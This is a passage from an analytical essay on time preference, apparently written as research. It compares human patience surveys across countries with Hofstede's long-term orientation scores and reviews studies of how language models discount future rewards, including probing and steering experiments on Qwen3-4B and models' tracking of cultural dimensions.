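*V* is what the reward is worth to him today, *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay in years and *r* is his discount rate. If *r* is 0.5, the $140 is worth 140/1.5, or about $93, so he takes the $100.

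The hyperbolic model uses a slightly different formula:

$$V = \frac{A}{1+kD}$$

With *k* at 0.5, the $140 is again worth $93 to him, so he takes the $100. The models' predictions differ when both rewards are further away. The table shows what each reward is worth to him as the date of the $100 approaches, with the $140 always coming a year later.

| Time until the $100 | $100, exponential | $140, exponential | $100, hyperbolic | $140, hyperbolic |
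|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $13.17 | $12.29 | $28.57 | $35.00 |
| 1 year | $66.67 | $62.22 | $66.67 | $70.00 |
| 6 months | $81.65 | $76.21 | $80.00 | $80.00 |
| None | $100.00 | $93.33 | $100.00 | $93.33 |

An exponential chooser prefers the $100 however far away the payments are, because the $140 is always worth 93% as much to him. A hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for the $140 when both payments are far off, but switches to the $100 once the first payment is six months away.

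Wang, Rieger and Hens (2016), in *How time preferences differ*, surveyed people in 53 countries and found the hyperbolic pattern in all of them. A country therefore doesn't have a single discount rate for every delay, so a test with a one-month delay may rank countries differently from one with a ten-year delay.

### Which countries are patient

The largest survey of patience covers 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, asked each person to choose five times between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. If someone chose the money today, the next question offered more for waiting, and if they chose to wait, it offered less. The five answers placed each person on a 32-step scale from very impatient to very patient. The sums were scaled to the country's median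 household income, and the interviewers told people to assume no inflation.

These choices make up 71% of the patience index. The rest is a self-rating of how willing people are to give something up today to benefit more later. None of the payments were real, but this probably matters little. Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020), in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*, randomly assigned people in Spain and Nigeria to real or imaginary payments and found that both groups made mostly the same choices.

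The most patient populations are in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. The United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean and Western Europe 0.49, while South and East Asia are exactly at the mean. Eastern Europe is slightly below it, at −0.12, although several of its countries score high on long-term orientation.

Falk and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.44 between their patience index and Hofstede's long-term orientation scores across 56 countries. Dong, Tol and Wang (2024), in *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, found only 0.29 using a 2015 version of the scores. They converted Falk's index into discount rates for weighing future climate damage. The table shows the index for ten countries, calculated backwards from those rates, beside the 2010 edition of Hofstede's scores.

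| Country | Long-term orientation | Patience (world mean = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 14 | −0.38 |
| United States | 26 | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 44 | −0.26 |
| Turkey | 46 | −0.05 |
| India | 51 | −0.11 |
| Netherlands | 67 | at least 0.93 |
| Russia | 81 | −0.08 |
| Germany | 83 | 0.62 |
| China | 87 | 0.40 |
| Japan | 88 | 0.11 |

Iran is low on both long-term orientation and patience, and Germany is high on both. But among the ten countries, the United States has the second-lowest long-term orientation score and the second-highest patience score, while Japan has the highest long-term orientation score but is barely above the world mean for patience. The correlation across the ten countries is about 0.29, using 0.93 as the Netherlands' patience score, and it rises to about 0.61 without the United States. A comparison of only a few countries could therefore give very different results depending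 on which ones are included.

Nationality is also a fairly weak predictor of how patient a particular person is. Only 13.5% of the variation in Falk's index is between countries. The rest is between people in the same country, though some of that is measurement error.

### Does one trait lie behind all the measures?

There is a reasonable case that long-term orientation is the same as patience. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021), in *Universal time preference*, collected ten measures from six international studies, including long-term orientation, GLOBE's two future orientation scores and several questions about money. They extracted a single factor, which they interpret as a country's general time preference. It accounts for 31% of the variation between countries and helps predict credit ratings and years of schooling after controlling for national wealth.

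However, long-term orientation has the lowest weight of the ten measures, at 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the share of people who would wait a month for a larger payment.

| Measure | Correlation with Falk's patience | Correlation with long-term orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Falk's patience | | 0.36 |
| Share who would wait a month for more money | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Long-run discount factor | 0.38 | −0.05 |
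| GLOBE future orientation, practices | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| GLOBE future orientation, values | −0.54 | −0.43 |

(The discount factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps per year of delay, so a higher number means more patience.)

Answers to the questions about money correlate with each other, and GLOBE's practices scores correlate most strongly with Falk's patience measure. Long-term orientation correlates modestly with waiting a month and not at all with long-run discounting. Its correlation with the combined index is 0.60, but the index includes it, and for a country with no other data the index is just the long-term orientation score.

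National wealth could produce some of this overlap, since financially secure people can more easily wait for money. *Economic Inequality and Instability Impacts Long-Term Decision-Making Around the World*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study led by Kai Ruggeri that asked more than 13,000 people in 61 countries to choose between options such as "$500 today or $550 in 12 months". People with more money, and those in more stable and equal economies, were less likely to take the smaller sum now. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because in the 53-country survey long-term orientation still predicted waiting after Wang, Rieger and Hens controlled for GDP, growth and inflation.

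Individualism also predicted waiting, and in Falk's data it has a correlation of 0.65 with patience, much higher than long-term orientation does. So if a model's simulated Americans and Swedes wait longer for money than its simulated Iranians, the difference might fit the countries' individualism scores better than their long-term orientation scores.

Thrift is the part of long-term orientation that sounds most like patience, but the two seem almost unrelated at the country level. Falk and colleagues compared their patience index with the share of people who name thrift as an important quality for children, and the correlation was 0.09 across 60 countries. People in richer countries name thrift less often, although they are more patient. My best guess is that parents with little money have to teach their children not to waste it, however they feel about the future.

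### Americans and Japanese people

Yamamoto, McDonald and Read (2025), in *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?*, got the opposite result from Falk's survey. They asked 768 Americans and 701 Japanese people, recruited online, whether they would rather have a normal month's income today or twice as much in a year. Of the Japanese participants, 68.6% chose to wait, compared with 41.8% of the Americans. In a second experiment with about 200 people from each country, 72.3% of the Japanese participants and 41.8% of the Americans chose to wait.

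The participants also made 27 choices between smaller and larger sums. Yamamoto and colleagues used these choices to estimate each person's *k* in the hyperbolic formula, this time with the delay in days. The average was 0.009 in Japan and 0.038 in the United States. At those rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth $79 to a Japanese participant and $47 to an American one.

These averages probably exaggerate how impatient a typical participant is. Someone with a *k* of 0.009 would value double a month's pay, received in a year, at less than half a month's pay today and would refuse to wait for it, yet most of the Japanese participants said they would wait. A few very impatient people may have raised the averages, and people also tend to discount large sums less than small ones.

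It isn't clear why the two studies disagree about which country is more patient. The question about a month's income is quite similar to Falk's, with the same delay and sums that depend on income, so the wording is unlikely to be the main reason. The samples differ more. Falk's were nationally representative and date from 2012, while Yamamoto and colleagues used a different crowdsourcing website in each country, and the workers on the two sites may differ. Falk's index also includes the self-rating, on which Japanese respondents may have rated themselves modestly.

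More data should help resolve the disagreement. According to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, psychologists at the University of Bonn set out to survey around 15,000 people in 77 countries about such choices, with participation open until August 2026. For now, a model that simulates Japanese people as more patient than Americans matches one study and contradicts the other.

### Does grammar make people patient?

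The economist Keith Chen proposed in 2013 that part of the difference between countries comes from language. English speakers normally have to mark the future, as in "I will go shopping", but Japanese speakers can use the same sentence for a trip they are making now and one they will make tomorrow. Chen reasoned that people who speak about the future as they speak about the present feel closer to it, and so save more.

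Falk and colleagues found that countries whose languages mark the future weakly are more patient, with a correlation of 0.32 across 68 countries. But patience correlates more strongly, at 0.57, with speaking a language that doesn't allow people to drop pronouns such as "I" and "she", a feature with no obvious connection to time. As a region, the United States, Canada and Australia have the highest average patience, although most of their people speak English, which marks the future strongly.

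One likely reason for such correlations is that languages are related. German, Dutch and Swedish have similar grammar because they descend from a common ancestor, and their speakers share some history and are mostly well off. Counting them as three independent cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2015, Chen and the linguists Seán Roberts and James Winters repeated his analysis with controls for how closely the languages are related. The correlation with saving weakened, remaining statistically significant in several tests but not in the strictest ones.

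Another way round the problem is to compare people who speak the same language. Keller (2024) studied nearly 3,500 school and university students whose language allows both the present and the future tense for future events. If the hypothesis were right, those who preferred the present tense would tend to be more patient. Keller found no consistent relationship between tense choice and patience across four samples, some with real payments and some without.

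There is little reason to expect switching languages to change anyone's patience through grammar alone. GPT-3.5's answers on CDEval were more long-term in German and Chinese than in English, which is consistent with Chen's hypothesis, but three languages are too few to test it.

### Three people who would confuse the tests

Correlations between countries cannot show what a single answer means, and here it helps to imagine particular people. (The VSM isn't meant for scoring individuals, so the scores below only show how the formula treats their answers.)

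The first example is a shopkeeper who saves all year to pay for his village's festival. He never forgets a favour, is very proud of his country and believes in persistence. He would probably wait for the $140, since he already waits every year for the festival. But on the VSM, his traditional values would cancel out his thrift and persistence, leaving only the constant *C*. Some researchers who study companies would readily count him as long-term oriented. *How Does Long-Term Orientation Influence the Investments of Venture Capitals?* describes long-term orientation as valuing both the past and the future, with futurity, continuity and perseverance as its components.

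Two colleagues might each put a tenth of their salary into a pension and answer 2 on favours, thrift and persistence. One answers 1 on national pride, meaning very proud, and scores *C* − 25. The other is not proud of their country at all and scores *C* + 75. They would get the same result on a discounting test, but their VSM scores are 100 points apart. The United States may show the same pattern at the national level, if its people are both patient about money and proud of their country.

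The third is a market trader who keeps careful accounts and orders his stock months ahead, but takes the $100 now. He may have a debt that grows faster than the offer, expect prices to rise, or doubt that the person offering the money will still be there in a year. Brañas-Garza and colleagues point out that all of these can make people choose the sooner payment without being impatient. Or he may prefer having money now. Planning ability is skill at finding the steps to a goal and putting them in order, and it doesn't determine how much he values a distant goal.

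Reasoning about time, which includes working out dates, durations and the order of events, is different again because it has right answers, unlike a choice between two rewards. A discounting test can still mix this reasoning with patience. Yamamoto and colleagues describe, for example, a choice between $80 today and $85 in 157 days, where waiting earns about 14.5% a year in simple interest. Someone who calculates this and knows that her bank pays 3% has a good reason to wait, even if she wants to spend the money soon and has to borrow a little in the meantime. Her choice then reflects interest rates more than patience.

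This may be one reason Falk and colleagues found that, in almost every country, people who rate themselves as good at maths are more patient. It is also a reason for caution with language models, which can often do the calculation easily.

### Using a discounting test in place of a survey

A discounting test is a poor substitute for a test of long-term orientation. Falk's patience index correlates with countries' long-term orientation scores at 0.29 to 0.44, depending on the scores and the method, so the two measures share only about 8% to 19% of their variation. Even a model that reproduced every country's patience score perfectly would have only these modest correlations with long-term orientation.

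The test is more useful for the narrower question of whether a model gives much weight to future rewards. If it usually takes $100 now over $140 in a year, it probably doesn't, whatever it answers about thrift. The opposite result shows less, because a model could be patient about money and still put family and tradition first. The woman with the bonus, for example, could wait a year for a larger payment and then spend all of it on the family gathering.

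Researchers who want to compare a model's patience across countries should use data on patience, such as Falk's. Among the survey dimensions, GLOBE's future orientation practices match patience much more closely than long-term orientation does, correlating with it at 0.68 across 43 countries.

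## How models choose between sooner and later rewards

Researchers have also given language models the choices that economists use to measure people's patience. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made very impatient choices in 2023, while most newer models choose the later reward if it includes modest interest. But the same model can make patient choices in one test and impatient ones in another, and there is no good evidence that models' choices reflect differences between countries.

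### GPT in 22 languages

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) ran the test that comes closest to a cultural one. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants paid in tokens, and to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. They combined nine extra delays, from 1 to 36 months, with seven annual interest rates, from 5% to 200%, for a total of 63 choices in each language. Both payments were in the future because people often give special weight to money they can have immediately.

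GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in 22% of cases and GPT-4 in 16%. GPT-3.5 was about as likely to wait for 5% interest as for 200%, but it responded to the amounts when both payments came on the same date. It therefore seems to have compared the dates first and the amounts only if the dates were equal. No discount rate can describe such choices, so Goli and Singh estimated rates only for GPT-4.

Their method combines the exponential formula from the previous section with some randomness. If *V*<sub>s</sub> and *V*<sub>l</sub> are the present values of the sooner and later payments at a discount rate *r*, then

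$$P(\text{sooner}) = \frac{V_s^{1/\mu}}{V_s^{1/\mu} + V_l^{1/\mu}}$$

When *μ* is close to zero, the model always takes the payment with the higher present value, and when *μ* is very large, it chooses at random. Suppose *r* is 2 (a rate of 200%), *μ* is 0.5, and the model must choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and 2,000 tokens a year after that. The extra year divides the value of the larger payment by three, making it worth about two-thirds as much as the smaller one. The formula then gives a 69% chance of taking the smaller payment. Goli and Singh looked for the values of *r* and *μ* that made GPT-4's actual choices most likely.

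They did this separately for the ten languages that mark the future weakly, such as German, Japanese and Mandarin, and the twelve that mark it strongly, such as English, Russian and Spanish. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the discount rate, where a rate of 1 means 100% a year.

| | Weak marking | Strong marking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 gives only its choice | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.948 to 2.210 |
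| GPT-4 explains its choice first | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.301 to 1.470 |

GPT-4 was slightly more patient in the languages with weak marking, as Chen's hypothesis predicts. At the midpoints of the intervals in the first row, 100 tokens due in a year are worth about 35 today in these languages and 32 in the others. When GPT-4 explained its choices, the gap shrank and the intervals overlapped.

The intervals also look too narrow for a conclusion about grammar. They seem to be based on the thousands of answers rather than the 22 languages, even though results varied widely between languages. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. Several of the languages with weak marking, including Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, are also closely related, which was a weakness of Chen's evidence too.

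Translation may account for some of the differences. GPT translated the prompts, and Goli and Singh had the model's explanations translated back into English. "Chip" was among the most typical words in the explanations about risk, so some prompts probably offered chips, as in a casino, which could make waiting seem riskier. In two further experiments with real currencies, the estimated rate was 1.188 for dollars in English and 1.287 for kroner in Danish. Because Danish marks the future weakly, GPT-4 should have been more patient in Danish. It appeared less patient, but the difference is within the margin of error.

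The results also match long-term orientation scores poorly. Both models chose the later reward least often in Russian, but Russia has a high long-term orientation score, 81, in the 2010 edition of Hofstede's data. In Falk and colleagues' survey, Russians are close to the world mean for patience.

When GPT-4 gave only its choice, its discount rate was above 1 in every language. The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all found rates below 1, including 0.04 to 0.3 for choices in dollars. The model results are from 2023 models, and no published study appears to have repeated the 22-language experiment on newer ones.

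### Choosing on behalf of a user

Newer models are far more patient, at least when they choose for someone else. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tests patience by having the model choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The one-year offers run from $101 to $120 in one-dollar steps. Fish and colleagues gave the model each offer 20 times and swapped the order of the options in half of the trials.

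A perfectly consistent model with a discount rate of 5% would refuse every one-year offer below about $105 and accept every offer above it, so its choices would form a single step on a graph. Fish and colleagues compared each model's choices with the steps for all rates from 0% to 20% and took the rate of the closest step as the model's implied interest rate. Their reliability score is 1 minus the average distance between the choices and that step, so a model that switched back and forth between refusing and accepting would score lower.

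A separate experiment tested whether the models could do the calculation. The prompt stated an interest rate to use, and the offers were close to the point where the correct answer changes. The last column of the table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | Implied interest rate | Reliability | Correct when given a rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 100% |
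| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 97% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% | 0.91 | 99% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 0.95 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | 0.88 | 97% |

GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were their companies' newest models in the test, which covers releases up to November 2025. Newer models tended to be more consistent, but not always more patient. Gemini 3 Pro Preview needed about $112 in a year to give up $100 now, while Gemini 2.5 Pro needed about $105.

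Most people would probably seem much less patient than the models on this test. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, more than half of the Americans refused to wait a year for double a month's income, so they would presumably turn down all of the one-year offers here. A model as impatient as the 2023 GPT-4 would also turn them down, which would put it at 20%, the top of the scale and far above any model tested.

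It isn't clear how much of the change since 2023 comes from the models and how much from the prompts. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 to act as a participant with its own reward, while Fish and colleagues told the models to decide for a user and explain why. The second request invites financial advice, and the implied rates of 4% to 7% look like ordinary returns on savings or investments. The models may simply be comparing each offer with what the user could earn elsewhere. That would be good advice about money, but the woman with the bonus would learn very little from it about how the model weighs her course against her family.

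Fish and colleagues also tested whether the result depends on who the user is. They added 36 names to the prompt for six of the models. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in implied interest rates, and the names had no significant effect overall. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave different answers for men's and women's names, in the same direction as the gender difference in Falk's survey. But the names came from an American study of discrimination and were typical of Black and white Americans, so the test doesn't cover nationality.

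### Telling a model to value the future

A model that is patient by default may still be able to act impatiently when asked, and vice versa. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* by telling 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented".

Each model saw a list of eight choices between a few cents soon and a few cents in four weeks. It had to reply with only the number of the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. Mazyaki and colleagues converted this number into a discount factor, the share of its value that the later payment keeps. The factor could range from 0.62 to 0.95, so results under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33.

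Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that difference. Most of the other models hardly changed their answers, and some, including GPT-4o, changed them in the wrong direction, discounting the later payment more heavily when told to be future-oriented than when told to be present-oriented. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer regardless of the prompt.

The answer format may explain some of these failures. Someone who values the future switches early in the list, so the correct response to "be future-oriented" is a low number. A model could easily associate the future with later questions and give a high number instead. Most of the models had to answer immediately, while the two that succeeded are reasoning models, which can work through the list first. GPT-4o might have followed the same instruction if it had faced one choice at a time.

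The range of offers is also very different from the one in EconEvals. In one choice, a model can have 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Waiting earns about 5%, or roughly 95% a year with compounding. All the models in EconEvals would presumably wait for that, so even a model that gives the most patient answer in this test could be very impatient.

Mazyaki and colleagues also told each model that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. None of the 12 models changed its choices by location, although Americans are among the most patient people in Falk's survey and Iranians are well below the world mean. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini did respond to other descriptions, becoming more patient when told they were a finance minister and less patient when told they were in a national disaster.

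The difference is probably that the disaster prompt gives a reason for impatience by mentioning scarce resources and an uncertain future. The location prompt gives only a place name, a problem it shares with cultural prompting on surveys.

### Irregular choices

A discount rate is a useful summary only if a model's choices follow a regular pattern, with longer waits requiring larger premiums. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for this pattern in choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days, with delays of up to 180 days. For each delay, they estimated the premium at which a model would choose the later payment half the time.

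With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the later reward for less extra money as the delay grew, the opposite of the expected pattern. The larger Qwen3-8B followed the expected pattern, although it discounted only weakly over short delays. Most of the models, including several reasoning models, did not follow it.

The offers may have been too generous to measure discounting well. Several were similar to $6 today or $7 in two weeks, a 17% return. A model that compared such offers with a normal investment return would almost always wait, and the few times it took the money sooner could then bias the estimate in either direction. Tak and colleagues did find that reasoning models tend to choose the option that brings in the most money, even without instructions to do so. But this doesn't fully explain Qwen3-4B's reversed pattern, because a model that always waited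 would show no pattern.

A second study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), found that Qwen models' apparent patience depends on how researchers measure it. The researchers gave models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices, such as $31 today or $85 in seven days, and used the answers to estimate *k*, the discount parameter in the hyperbolic formula, with the delay in days. Qwen3-4B had a *k* of 0.0025, and a Claude model and a Gemini model both had 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people in an earlier study. At these rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth $93 to Qwen3-4B and $72 to a typical person.

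Rios-Sialer and colleagues then changed the later amount in each question until the model's choice flipped. With this method, Qwen3-4B's median *k* was 0.018, so it now appeared less patient than people. A one-dollar difference sometimes reversed its choice without changing its reasoning.

Qwen3-4B became less patient when asked to explain its choice before answering. It chose the immediate reward in 17 of the 27 questions, even over 20 times the money later. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing "immediate access". At a smaller amount it had cited inflation, which could hardly matter over seven days. GPT-4 had become more patient when it explained its choices, so explanations don't affect all models the same way.

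The same experiment suggests a risk in cultural prompting. Real heroin users discount later rewards about twice as steeply as other people. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer as a heroin user and explain its choices, it chose the later payment in 22 of 27 questions. One reason it gave was that waiting would help with "my recovery". The model seems to have drawn on advice about how a heroin user should behave. It could make the same mistake with a nationality, for example by giving a Japanese persona the patience praised in Japanese proverbs.

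### Payments that arrive too late

Suppose the woman with the bonus decides to invest it but needs the money within two years to pay for a longer course. An investment that pays out in ten years is useless to her, however much it earns. Asking a model which investment she should choose tests its reasoning about time rather than its patience, because the question has a right answer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models with 960 prompts each. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also stated a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

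| Deadline | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 94% | 88% |
| 6 months | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

The study is mainly about Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. With no deadline, it consistently preferred the ten-year payment, choosing it 92% of the time when it was listed second and 100% when it was listed first. With a deadline of one to five years, it chose a payment that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time.

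The model nearly always picked whichever option came first, which is why those figures look like indecision. With a two-year deadline, it never gave the same answer in both orders of the options. The size of the reward made almost no difference.

The original Qwen3-4B was wrong more often at these deadlines, and its errors depended less on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year payment more often as the deadline became more distant, even though that payment would still arrive too late. It seems to have matched a distant deadline with a distant reward without comparing the dates.

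Several larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, got 95% to 100% of these questions right. Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models did so with a simple rule, choosing the sooner payment for any deadline under ten years. But the later payment arrives at ten years, so correct reasoning would produce the same answers. Their best evidence is that the order of the options began to affect the smaller Claude models' answers at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. This did not happen with Opus 4.7, so the argument is much weaker for that model.

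The preference for the ten-year payment when there is no deadline is weaker evidence of patience than it seems, because the return for waiting is high. Growing from $20,000 to $100,000 in nine and a half years takes a return of about 18% a year, and reaching $500,000 takes about 40%. All the implied interest rates in EconEvals are lower than that. GPT-5.4 chose the $100,000 in 62.5% of cases and the two larger sums every time, which suggests that the return affected its choices. The Qwen models chose even the $100,000 more than 90% of the time.

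Some averages in the condition without a deadline are also misleading because the order of the options affects the model's choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment in 55% of cases overall, but in 94% when that option was listed second and 17% when it was listed first. Researchers therefore need to report results for both orders before describing a model as having no default preference.

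### Inside Qwen3-4B

The deadline failures could occur because Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 doesn't represent the deadline internally, or because it does but doesn't use it properly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the model's internal activity, which helps distinguish between these explanations.

The model processes text in 36 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these numbers whether a text was about the short or the long term. The best probe, at layer 26, was right 99.2% of the time. When the researchers plotted these numbers for 17 deadlines, from seconds to centuries, the deadlines appeared roughly in order.

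At the end of the user's message, the model's activity clearly reflected the length of the deadline, but not yet which payment the model would choose. Over the next few positions, just before the reply began, the activity separated into two groups, one for each choice. So the model seems to register how far away the deadline is, and the error probably occurs when it turns this information into a choice.

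A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly. In one experiment, they copied parts of this activity from one prompt into another with a different deadline and checked whether the model's choice changed. The parts that mattered most were in the upper half of the model, particularly at layer 24. In another experiment, they added a fixed pattern of activity that the probes had linked to the long term. Adding it at layer 22 multiplied the odds that the model would prefer a long-term completion to a short-term one by about 3.4. It also made the model's free-form answers more strategic, while the opposite pattern made them more concerned with urgent problems. Making the added pattern too strong reduced the quality of the text.

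This suggests that researchers can locate and change a model's preference between sooner and later rewards, and that the preference is not only a side effect of wording. But the same layers also hold information unrelated to time. Another probe could tell with about 95% accuracy whether an earlier step in a chain of arithmetic contained an error.

None of these prompts named a country. An obvious next experiment would be to tell the model to answer as someone from Japan or Egypt and see whether the activity moves towards the long-term or the short-term pattern. If it didn't move, that would suggest the model doesn't connect the country with time preference, however it answers surveys.

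### Comparisons with national patience data

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) is the only study here that compares models' choices with patience scores for many countries. However, its experiment does not measure patience about money.

In a study by He and colleagues, five models acted as assistants to a user in each of 193 countries. The user has just arrived at an appointment and is offered a partial refund for waiting an hour. The model accepts or refuses for the user. The researchers varied the refund from $1 to $25 and calculated the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

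They then measured how well national scores on Rieger and colleagues' general patience index and World Bank data on national mean income explain these amounts. The figures below are shares of the variation explained, averaged over three wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Explained by patience (111 countries) | Explained by mean income (113 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30% | 82% |
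| GLM-5.2 | 28% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 26% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7% | 24% |

(For Mistral Large 3, the averages leave out one wording, with which it demanded $25 for every country.)

Patience explains up to 37% of the variation when He and colleagues use only the 83 countries with complete data. But this modest relationship probably runs in the wrong direction. Patient people should mind an hour's wait less, so a model that accounted for national patience would accept smaller payments on their behalf. All five models instead required the largest payments for Europeans, and Western Europeans are among the more patient people in Falk's survey. DeepSeek-V4-Pro required an average of $6.60 for a user in Europe and $2.30 for one in Africa.

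The models seem to value an hour at roughly what the user might earn in it. People in richer countries also tend to be more patient about money, so patience scores would explain some of the variation even if patience had no effect on the models' choices.

No published study appears to have given a model choices between money now and money later for many countries and compared the results with national patience data. Goli and Singh compared languages, and their human benchmarks came from a few studies. Mazyaki and colleagues tried only three locations and found no effect.

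A better test could use existing data. A researcher could ask a model to answer Falk and colleagues' five questions as a person from each of the 76 countries in their survey, with the amounts scaled to local incomes as in the original. The analysis would have to control for national wealth, because answers that reflected only which countries are rich could otherwise appear to reflect which have more patient people.

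## How long-term orientation compares with the other dimensions

Long-term orientation is one of the dimensions on which models reflect differences between countries least accurately, and GPT-4 leaned further to one side on it than on any other. In one survey study, models did at least as badly on masculinity (now called achievement and success). Individualism is the only dimension on which models do fairly well in both surveys and advice.

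The table compares the six dimensions. The default leans are GPT-4's average scores on CDEval, where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is the high pole. The advice column gives the average correlation for the five models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested with personas, with the range in brackets. The survey column gives the average for Luther and Brown's eight models, using correlations calculated from their printed scores and the 2010 edition of Hofstede's data.

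| Dimension | Default lean | Tracking in advice | Tracking on surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term orientation | 0.77 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.08) | −0.10 |
| Indulgence | 0.67 | not tested | 0.69 |
| Individualism | 0.56 | 0.36 (0.18 to 0.46) | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.40 | 0.29 (0.03 to 0.39) | 0.15 |
| Masculinity | 0.32 | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.26) | −0.23 |
| Power distance | 0.24 | −0.16 (−0.49 to 0.14) | 0.26 |

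This comparison omits recognition and steerability because Dierking and colleagues average their main results over all six dimensions. Before one-sided training, their models were on average highly steerable towards either pole, which would be unlikely if steering had failed badly on one of the six.

### Default leans

GPT-4's answers leaned towards equality about as strongly as towards long-term orientation, scoring 0.26 below neutral on power distance and 0.27 above neutral on long-term orientation. They leaned less strongly towards indulgence and away from masculinity. All four leanings held in all seven of CDEval's domains.

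On the other two dimensions, GPT-4 leaned in opposite directions depending on the topic, which its average scores don't show. It scored 0.44 on individualism in questions about work and 0.63 in questions about the arts. Its uncertainty avoidance score was 0.27 for family and 0.59 for wellness, where it preferred the cautious option. A user asking about a holiday could therefore get less cautious advice than one asking about a medical symptom.

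GPT-3.5's averages were within 0.07 of GPT-4's on every dimension, but other models differed more. Wang and colleagues found that Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, scored 0.54 on power distance, which is slightly on the hierarchical side.

### Power distance in advice

Three of the five models have correlations above the significance threshold of about 0.33 on individualism, and three do on uncertainty avoidance, but none does on masculinity or long-term orientation. When the researchers translated the dilemmas instead of using personas, only individualism still had a positive average correlation, at 0.18. GPT-4's correlation on uncertainty avoidance was 0.39 with personas and −0.35 with translation.

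Power distance looks like a worse failure than long-term orientation, because a clearly negative correlation means that naming the country makes the advice fit worse, while a correlation of zero means only that naming it doesn't help. GPT-4's correlation for power distance is −0.49. Malaysia scores 100 on this dimension and Denmark 18, so GPT-4 would tend to encourage a Malaysian more than a Dane to argue with the boss. A developer could improve the fit by deleting the country from the prompt.

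However, the minus sign may be a mistake, because Kharchenko and colleagues report good sorting accuracy for power distance. If 50 is the dividing line between high and low, GPT-4o sorted 31 of the 36 countries correctly on power distance, six more than if it had called every country high. The equivalent gain was eight countries on individualism, four on masculinity, one on uncertainty avoidance and none on long-term orientation.

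It is hard to see how advice that correlates negatively with countries' power distance scores could sort so many countries correctly. The sorting may have ignored direction, or the researchers may have correlated the scores with the share of *low* power distance answers, which would reverse every sign. In that case, GPT-4's −0.49 would become 0.49, the best persona result for any model on any dimension. Long-term orientation does badly on both measures, and reversing the sign would not improve its correlation, which is near zero.

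### One set of survey answers, three rankings

Luther and Brown write that individualism came closest to the human data. Sukiennik and colleagues used the same questionnaire but put individualism among the harder dimensions, along with masculinity and indulgence. They found power distance and uncertainty avoidance easier, and did not list long-term orientation in either group.

Much of this disagreement could come from the choice of measure. The table applies three measures to Luther and Brown's data. The deviation ratio, a version of Sukiennik and colleagues' formula, divides the countries' average distance from their six-country mean by the models' average error, so a higher ratio is better.

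| Dimension | Range of published scores | Average error | Correlation | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 20 to 91 | 23.3 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Indulgence | 24 to 68 | 22.9 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
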